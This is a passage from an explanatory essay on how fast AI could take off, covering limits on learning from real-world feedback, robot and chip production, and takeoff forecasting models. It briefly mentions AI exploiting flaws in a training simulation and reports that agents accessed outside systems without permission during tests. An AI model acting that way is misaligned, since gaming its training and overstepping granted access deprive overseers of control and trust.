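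Simulations could supply the practice, but an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't easily tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Even automatic checks on software can mislead. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real programs. A simulated company would presumably be much harder to grade than a repaired program, and an AI trained in one might learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

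Reed also argues, more tentatively, that some of the necessary information does not exist yet. Customers reveal what they think of a new product by buying it or not, and an AI can't replace their choices by thinking more. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a successful business entirely in advance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become a superhuman manager, because human managers don't know how customers will respond either. An AI would surpass them if it learned faster from the first month's sales.

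In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the process in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each step depends on the one before, but the early steps also need feedback from the later ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company can't complete this loop on its own premises.

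Their main example is the self-driving car. According to Transformer, its developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn. The example applies best to work in which mistakes injure people. An AI that drafts contracts or plans deliveries can make many more attempts at once, and somebody can review them before they do any harm. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, which suggests that much of the delay came from inefficient learning, although they have already spent years learning how objects and people move.

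In a 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. They also think AI has little room to exceed the best human performance at many tasks. Chess was an exception because people could not calculate enough moves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, more practice in the world would not make AI far superhuman at these tasks either.

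In a later comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads, Narayanan says he expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the ill-defined work that connects those tasks. He therefore predicts no sudden jump even if AI completely automates the tasks in most office jobs. The same would apply to AI research, though the obstacle there would be the ill-defined work rather than slow feedback from the physical world.

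### What more intelligence can't speed up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to transform science within a decade of its arrival, but his *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) also gives one of the clearest lists of what could limit AI. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, much as an economist asks how much one more worker would add to a factory's output. Extra pilots, for example, don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei names five factors that could limit very intelligent AI in the same way.

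The first limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. The fourth is human constraints, which include laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. The last is physical law, which sets limits such as the speed of light.

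The factors on Amodei's list mostly limit what an intelligent system can achieve, and to a lesser extent how intelligent it can become. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, then asks what it would accomplish. Similarly, a lack of accelerator data limits what physicists can discover but doesn't make them worse at physics. The list is therefore weak evidence against a rapid rise in AI's ability to reason and learn, but much stronger evidence against AI soon discovering how to cure every disease. The first two factors matter for both, because an AI can't learn from an experiment before the result arrives.

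### An algorithm and a drug

The table below illustrates Amodei's point about speed by comparing two research projects, one on an algorithm and one on a drug. The times for the algorithm are illustrative and assume a main training run of 100 days and small tests that each use a ten-thousandth of its computation on a hundredth of its chips. Most of the times for the drug come from Amodei, but the time needed to prepare altered cells comes from McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay.

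| Step | Time | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: choose a change and program it | Perhaps two weeks for a person | Reduce the time to hours or less |
| Algorithm: run small tests | About a day each | Choose better tests and run fewer of them |
| Algorithm: run the main training | 100 days | Shorten later runs by making training more efficient |
| Drug: choose a target and design a molecule | Weeks or months for a person | Remove most of the wait |
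| Drug: prepare altered cells | Up to a week | Save days by inventing faster methods |
| Drug: test in cells | Days or weeks | Reduce the number of rounds |
| Drug: test in animals | Months or more | Do little until cell tests can replace animals |
| Drug: test in people and win approval | Often years, about one year at best | Find a stronger drug, which needs a smaller trial |

Suppose AI does all the thinking instantly. The algorithm then takes 110 days, for ten small tests, each building on the last, and the main training run. The drug takes about 20 months, for five two-week rounds of cell experiments, six months of animal tests and a year of human trials. That is less than six times as long, a smaller gap than one might expect between physical and digital work.

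The difference is much larger when an idea fails. Most bad algorithms fail a small test within a day, though some fail only in a large training run. A bad drug may look promising for a year and a half before a human trial shows that it doesn't work. A better algorithm can also shorten the next training run, whereas a successful drug doesn't make the next group of patients respond any sooner.

The estimate of one year for human trials is optimistic, since it assumes a drug that works very well. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei argues that trials often take so long because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit and weigh it against the side effects. More intelligence could shorten trials by finding better drugs. It helps least when the outcome takes a long time to appear, as with a drug meant to delay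 ageing. Transformer suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which of these medicines work.

Laboratories can test many drugs at once, so slow experiments limit how many experiments can build on earlier results more than they limit the total number of results. Amodei thinks AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His evidence is that good ideas have often come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

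Amodei's forecast assumes that AI directs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. Niko McCarty uses an example to show how much such a system would have to notice. The biologist Sam Rodriques and his colleagues spent six months finding out that one of their projects kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot that followed its instructions perfectly would have repeated the failure unless it could see an oily film on the dish and recognise that it shouldn't be there.

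Simulated cells would remove many of these delays, but McCarty argues that computation alone can't produce such simulations. When he wrote in 2024, biologists often had to test a plant gene in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, to learn whether it would make a working protein there. The bacterium has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, and the functions of hundreds of its genes were still unknown. An AI would need much more laboratory data before it could replace experiments with simulations.

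### Could AI learn the rest afterwards?

Davidson accepts that AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion might be unable to do most jobs, but he replies in the Forethought essay that it would have an excellent method for learning them. The method that produced a chess network can also master Go, even though the network itself can't play it. The transformer has likewise spread from text to robot control, and people study string theory using an ability to learn that evolved for life as hunter-gatherers.

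A developer could therefore use some digital tasks to look for an efficient learning method, test it on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few physical ones, and repeat until the method worked on all of them. The AI would then need about as much experience to learn a job as a person does, or less. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each to learn from. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

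His examples are good evidence that one learning method can serve many fields, but weaker evidence that a method developed on digital work will transfer to the physical world. Human learning evolved over a very long time to deal with weather, animals and other people before anyone used it for string theory. Davidson needs a method to transfer in the opposite direction, from a simplified setting to a messier one. Reed objects that developers can't recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems. The transformer's success with robots is a closer parallel, although those models still had to learn from data about robots.

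The 300 years of experience would also have a serious gap, because no recording would be longer than four months. A thousand recordings of managers would not include a single five-year plan from start to finish. They would show what each manager decided, but not what would have happened after a different decision. The recordings might be enough to make AI as good as a competent manager. To become much better than the best managers, it would probably have to make its own decisions and see the results, unless it could predict those results from other knowledge.

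Collecting the data could take longer than four months, too. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, and small difficulties like this could delay a takeoff by several years. Many companies would also refuse to give away the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors. Davidson thinks that AI developers could pay these companies more than their expected profits, or train a separate AI for each company's exclusive use. Separate AIs would learn more slowly, because each would train on only one company's data.

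Davidson's reply works better in some fields than in others. It is most convincing for accounting and much legal work, because both consist largely of documents, firms keep extensive records and some errors are found quickly. Engineers can simulate an electronic circuit accurately, but they need physical tests to find out how a new material will age. Forecasting has a huge record of past events, and developers can test a model on events that happened after its training data end. A model can learn persuasion from conversations with its users, but lasting changes in people's behaviour take months to observe. Cell biology and the management of large companies are the hardest cases, because they lack good simulators and the most important results arrive slowly.

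Patel offers some evidence that progress in a few fields improves ability in others. In his reply to objections, he describes GPT-6 as a narrow system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. It is still much better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects automated researchers to make a similar improvement in a single year. But developers trained the models between GPT-3 and GPT-6 on growing amounts of data from many fields and learned from how people used each one, so the improvement does not show that AI would progress as broadly without new data from outside.

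Both sides expect AI to need something from the world before it surpasses people at most kinds of work. In Davidson's account, the AI itself has to do very little, because people can make the recordings and carry out the few physical tests. In Reed's, AI has to work in thousands of real businesses and learn from what happens, which requires the means to act on a large scale and the consent of many customers. According to Transformer, optimists think AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while sceptics think it may take five years, twenty years or longer.

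## How fast could AI gain machines, factories and other means to act?

AI could get some means of acting in the world within minutes, but others take years to build. An AI agent can rent a server or place an order as soon as somebody gives it an account and a budget. If it needs more robots, power stations or chip plants than already exist, somebody has to build them. How quickly AI gains the means to act therefore depends mostly on how quickly factories can produce machines, including the machines for new factories.

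### Buying, hiring and running equipment

Markets can supply some things very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer spending up to about $30 million on computing power has almost no wait, because cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months at a time. It estimated that an order for tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year to negotiate and deliver.

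AI agents are not yet good at running a business on their own. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also says he has tried to automate his own job and failed. Agents do better with equipment and software. Language models already control robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 over concerns about its hacking abilities. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents accessed outside systems without permission during tests.

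Binder's remark about the shop is only an impression, but it fits Reed's argument that management is hard to learn from text. However skilled an agent becomes, it can only buy what exists. With unlimited money, it could outbid everyone else for this year's electric motors, but it would have to pay for new factories to get many more. Human labour is easier to get, because billions of people can already do manual work and an AI could hire them for tasks it can't do itself.

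### From human workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an industrial explosion in three stages, which could overlap. In the first, AI directs human workers.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Growth they expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | About ten times today's output, as a one-off gain |
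| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | A doubling about once a year at first |
| Very small-scale manufacturing | Tiny machines that build almost anything, possibly atom by atom | Eventually a doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would add a factor of three, and that former office workers would double the number of people doing physical work. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round down to ten. They think output could rise tenfold within a few years and then stop rising, because people can only work so efficiently.

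A tenfold gain looks too high. The factor of three assumes that AI could bring ordinary firms close to the standard of the best ones. Binder estimates a much smaller gain in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant does. Only about a third of such differences come from management and other things AI could improve, which implies a gain of roughly a sixth. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output without more tools and workshops. In Davidson's own earlier growth model, unlimited thinking raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines stays fixed.

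In the second stage, machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. They would multiply as a network rather than each copying itself. Factories would produce parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, until the whole network had doubled. To estimate how long this would take, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American factories produce with the equipment they need. In 2022 manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay misprints both as billions). If all that value consisted of new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

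Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as an average labourer, does about $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They raise this estimate to one or two years to allow for the cost of building new factories quickly, then lower it to about one year because AI would also do the thinking that goes into making robots.

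Both estimates assume that the owners reinvest everything the machines produce. In a reply to comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author concedes that the doublings would take five times as long if people went on reinvesting only 20% of output, as they do today. The essay's appendix also gives a more cautious estimate than its main text, with an initial doubling time of a few years.

Growth should accelerate as robots get cheaper. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the number of robots first doubles in a year, the first nine doublings take a little over four years in total and the tenth takes about six weeks.

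In the third stage, very small machines would copy themselves faster, because small things are quicker to build. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But a fruit fly can only make more fruit flies, and one of the authors accepts that it is unclear whether anything so small could rebuild a whole economy. A doubling time of days or weeks is therefore a guess about technology that does not exist.

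Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the software loop because AI will probably master cognitive work first. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves better records and happens entirely on computers. They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots may take one to four years. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

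Self-reinforcing growth is slower in physical industry than in software, but it may be more reliable. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for such growth is stronger in physical industry. One likely reason is that a robot factory can double its output by building a second factory from the same plans, while software improves only through new discoveries, which get harder to find.

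### How many robots could factories run by people make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited. They start from the factories and suppliers that exist today. The last column of the table assumes that this surge in demand comes at the end of 2027.

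| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No final estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No final estimate |
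| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The six-month doubling time for humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth. Manufacturers started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security.

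Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a surge in demand from earlier surges. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar boost would let the output of four-legged robots double every five to eight months, and the output of the established types every 10 to 16 months.

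That range leaves out the most and least encouraging cases they list. Synthetic rubber production went from hardly growing to growing 4.65-fold a year, while yearly growth in world production of the small drones that pilots steer by video rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold after the war in Ukraine began. None of these cases closely matches robot production. Robot manufacturers can't order car factories to switch products, as wartime governments could when they needed tanks, but a machine that replaces most manual labour would be worth far more to its makers than any of these products.

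Even with unlimited money, a company would probably need six to nine months to build a new factory in China. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. To make ten million humanoid robots a year, manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000 people, so finding workers is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

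Precision reducers are a tighter limit. A reducer sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that purpose. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, since they don't require clean rooms. But robots with very skilful hands might need three times as many reducers each.

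The study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything. It leaves out superhuman management of the factories and robots that build robots, both of which would speed things up. Better management could help from the start, but robots could help much only after manufacturers had made many capable ones, so leaving robots out probably makes little difference in the first year or two.

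### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Binder assumes the opposite, that AI and robots do all the work, and estimates how fast such an economy could grow using existing production methods. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s.

For example, imagine an economy with two industries, one making materials and the other making machines. Making $1 of machines takes 50 cents of materials. To produce $1 of output a year, the materials industry needs $2 of machines and the machine industry needs $1 of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

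Suppose this economy starts with $200 of machines, half in each industry. The materials industry produces $50 of materials, which is exactly enough for the other industry to make $100 of machines. Of these, $20 replace worn-out machines and $80 are left to expand both industries. The stock grows from $200 to $280, or by 40%, and at this rate it nearly doubles in two years. The same result follows from a formula:

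growth rate = 1 / (machines needed per $1 of yearly machine output) − share that wears out

Here the economy needs $1 of machines to assemble each $1 of new machines, and another $1 of machines to produce the materials, so the growth rate is 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4.

With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together without any running short of inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method. Binder applied it to American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and added the robots and computers needed to replace workers. The results below, from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assume that factories run around the clock except for maintenance and other unavoidable stops. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

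| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a realistic cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to start working, and buildings six | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

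An automated economy can grow much faster than today's, mainly because it can reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. If machines can do the work, new factories can be used to build more factories.

The cost of replacing workers matters more than Binder suggests in his article. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical calculation such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but doubling every year depends on fairly cheap robots.

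Growth could also be faster if engineers redesigned production for cheap machine labour. Binder's third part puts the doubling time at four to eight months in that case. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel than a mill does today. If robots cost much less than human workers, the older method would need less equipment for the same output, so the economy could double faster.

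### Why is the first doubling slower?

A yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The existing economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the small example, suppose that $140 of the $200 of machines make consumer goods, and only $60 make materials and more machines. In the first year, those $60 of machines produce $30 of new machines, of which $20 replace worn-out ones. Even if all the additional machines are used to make more materials and machines, the total stock doubles only in the seventh year. The next doubling takes about three years, because by then most of the stock is helping to build more.

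The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the American economy. Binder measures the economy's size by energy production, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. At today's working hours, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 1.9 years to double again. Running factories around the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and ordinary consumption would lengthen it to four or five years.

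A first doubling of output in about four years would be a fast takeoff by Davidson's ratio of doubling times, since output now doubles every few decades, but a slow one by Christiano's four-year test.

Much of the difference between Binder's answer and Denain and Rivière's comes from what they measure. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production of humanoid robots rises from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million at the end of 2030, doubling every six to eight months. This is faster than the whole economy grows in Binder's answer. Robot manufacturers can grow so quickly because they are tiny and can take metal, electricity and motors from other industries, which an entire economy cannot do.

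The two accounts roughly agree about robots in the early years. Binder's model has more than 20 million of them about four years after full automation, which he considers broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates. Those estimates stop before robots start to build robots in large numbers, whereas Binder's yearly doubling begins only after that point. Denain and Rivière's study is therefore the better guide to the first three years, while Binder's calculation is more useful for what could follow if automation is complete.

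### Are the robots good enough, and would people build them?

Binder treats robot hardware as nearly good enough already, but Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disagrees. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one modern robot hand has 94 sensors. Closing this gap would take new materials and artificial muscles, and engineers would have to test, for example, whether an artificial skin survives a month of heavy use. AI could suggest better designs and reduce the number of physical trials, but simulation would only partly replace those trials.

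Binder replies that a fairly simple machine can do skilled work without humanlike hands if its controller is competent. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery. The argument is convincing for digging, welding and assembly, especially in factories designed for robots, but less so for repairing pipes in old houses. An industrial explosion would not depend on such repairs.

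Growth could also start before automation is complete. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers, because workers whom machines replaced on other tasks could do the remaining work. Shortcomings in robot hands are therefore more likely to slow growth later than to prevent it from starting.

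Economists also object that models of explosive growth are very sensitive to diminishing returns, a point made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. If twice as many machines produce even slightly less than twice the output, growth eventually fades, though this can take a long time. If each doubling of machines raises output by 87% instead of 100%, and people reinvest a constant share of output, the growth rate halves only after ten doublings, when the economy has about 1,000 times as many machines. Diminishing returns of this size would rule out endless exponential growth but not a very large burst of growth.

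People would also have to choose such growth. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder expects competition to push countries towards it. If two countries start at the same size and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Governments could still restrict robots or protect consumption, and no one can predict from an input-output table whether they will.

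### Data centres and chip plants

More physical production would also speed up AI research if it supplied more computing power. Data centres are the quicker part to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time at just over a year to about 3.6 years for sites that will draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power station. Quartz (2026) reported that companies expected to open five such sites during the year, and that the fastest, Colossus 2, had a target of reaching a gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI generally counts from when workers begin to clear the land, so its building times leave out earlier planning.

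Computing hardware makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A company that could put up the buildings in weeks would still have to obtain the chips.

New chip plants take longer. TrendForce cites a study of 635 plants from 1990 to 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On average, the plants took 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. Semiconductor Digest reports that, including permits and design, American plants take 38 months and European ones 34, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20.

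The most advanced plants may take even longer. TSMC makes most leading AI chips, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that building a plant takes two to three years with "no shortcuts", and that another one to two years follow, SemiWiki reports. New plants often produce many faulty chips at first. Epoch AI allows four to five years in all for a new leading-edge plant, including permits. *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas to take five to ten years.

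Manufacturers can add capacity faster by upgrading existing plants. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years, mainly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. TSMC is converting some production lines to its more advanced 3-nanometre process, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). In October 2026, TSMC also announced a new plant in Taiwan that should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement, though preparations may have started earlier.

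Computing power could grow more slowly as projects get larger, because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. By simple extrapolation of its growth, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but these delays would push the date to about 2035. Faster construction by robots or heavy government spending in advance could shorten the delays.

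In comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that chip production could be the main obstacle to a yearly doubling of physical capital. Binder doubts this, replying that chip plants are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long building times by starting more plants at once. This works for an economy that has been growing for several years and can plan ahead, but not at the start of a takeoff. If plants take two years to build, starting more of them adds no chips during those two years.

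At that point, the growth of the chip stock depends on plants that people decided to build years earlier. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI research speeds up tenfold in about 17 months. A chip plant started on the first day would still be under construction when the 17 months ended, even at the average Taiwanese pace. A data centre started on the same day could be open by then, if its owner had found enough chips to fill it.

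## How do takeoff models weight the three conditions?

Much of the disagreement between the main takeoff models about research ability, compute and actuation arises because they forecast different things. The difference is much like that between forecasting how capable AI could become within a year and how large the economy could become within ten. A chip plant takes years to build, so the first forecast can leave out new plants, but the second can't.

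### Crossing a gap in compute

The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Davidson published in 2023, influenced many of the later models. It measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

effective compute = training budget × computation per dollar × software efficiency

As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the world's cognitive tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guesses that training AI to do all of these tasks would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. Training AI to do a fifth of them, by economic value, would take a ten-thousandth as many. Takeoff is the time needed to cross this gap, which is 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth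 would probably be faster than fivefold and could be as fast as a hundredfold.

Some of that speed comes from AI itself. Davidson guessed that once AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and by more as it took over other tasks. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. AI's research ability thus speeds up a takeoff that larger training runs and human researchers would eventually produce anyway.

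Takeoff in this model requires compute but not new factories. In takeoffs of less than a year, developers get much of the extra compute by using a larger share of existing chips. The means to act in the world have little effect on the result because Davidson counts what AI could readily do, whether or not anybody has put it to work. They matter much more in his separate forecast for the economy. He thought AI's abilities would probably cross the gap in about three years, but that people would take about ten years to put AI to work across nearly the same range of tasks, even if it did what its developers intended.

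Davidson gave a 25% probability to a takeoff of less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. These figures depend heavily on the guess that training human-level AI takes 10^36 operations. With 10^31 instead, the probability of a takeoff within a year rises to 40%, and within three years to 70%. If human-level AI is very hard to train, developers will already be using a large share of the world's chips when they get close, and will have less room to expand quickly.

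With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Later forecasters kept the idea of effective compute. Some looked more closely at how AI would do research, and others at how the economy would pay for chips.

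### Research judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The takeoff forecast behind it starts with AI that can outperform a leading company's best programmers. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next on the way to superintelligence, then divides that time by how many times faster AI makes research. If AI makes research ten times as fast throughout a step that would take people ten years, the step takes one year.

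This forecast is the clearest case of a takeoff driven by research ability, because the stock of chips stays fixed and AI needs no factories or robots. The speed-up grows as AI improves, and with the median settings each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, predicts less acceleration from this loop because it includes experiments. It divides research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once AI has taken over the coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mainly on getting more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

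In the median case, if research taste improves and everything else stays fixed, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes just over a year, compared with about six weeks in the older forecast. The uncertainty is large, however. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

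In this model, AI can still reach superintelligence with a weak self-improvement loop, because the company's supply of chips keeps growing. It takes longer, however, and depends on the added compute. If taste improves quickly, more compute just speeds up the takeoff.

The model leaves out AI that designs chips, makes them or automates the rest of the economy. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusts its results by judgement, mainly to account for these omissions and for the possibility that AI companies will turn to research that needs less compute. With his settings, the model gives a 26% probability that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within a year, and 43% that it follows within three years. He raises these figures to 30% and 60%, and attributes much of the three-year increase to hardware and economic automation. As a rough guide to the weight he gives actuation,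 these adjustments suggest that it matters little in the first year and a good deal by the third.

The AI Futures Project has revised the model twice since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) allows for the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The update also estimates that AI progress has run at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

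The model still leaves out hardware automation, so another of its developers, Brendan Halstead, limits how long a simulated takeoff can last. He draws the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because he thinks automated hardware research would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely. He also gives a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps will make the takeoff last at least six months. These are guesses, but like Lifland's, they imply that actuation shortens slow takeoffs and hardly affects the fastest ones.

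The starting date is less certain than these revisions may suggest. The original model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to how quickly the doublings in task length speed up. Changing that setting alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

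The mid-2026 revision relies less on task length and gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates the current speed-up at a factor of 2 and thinks automated coding corresponds to a factor of about 20. He expects the factor minus 1 to double every five months, so rising from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months. The speed-up is easier to interpret than task length, but its current value is hard to measure, and the estimate relies partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

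### When money has to buy the chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) forecasts world output as well as AI's abilities. It describes an imaginary planner who divides output among consumption, ordinary equipment, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. This raises output, which can then pay for more compute.

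For software research, GATE uses the same loop equation as the models of a software intelligence explosion, with one important change. Spending on research, I, takes the place of research effort:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

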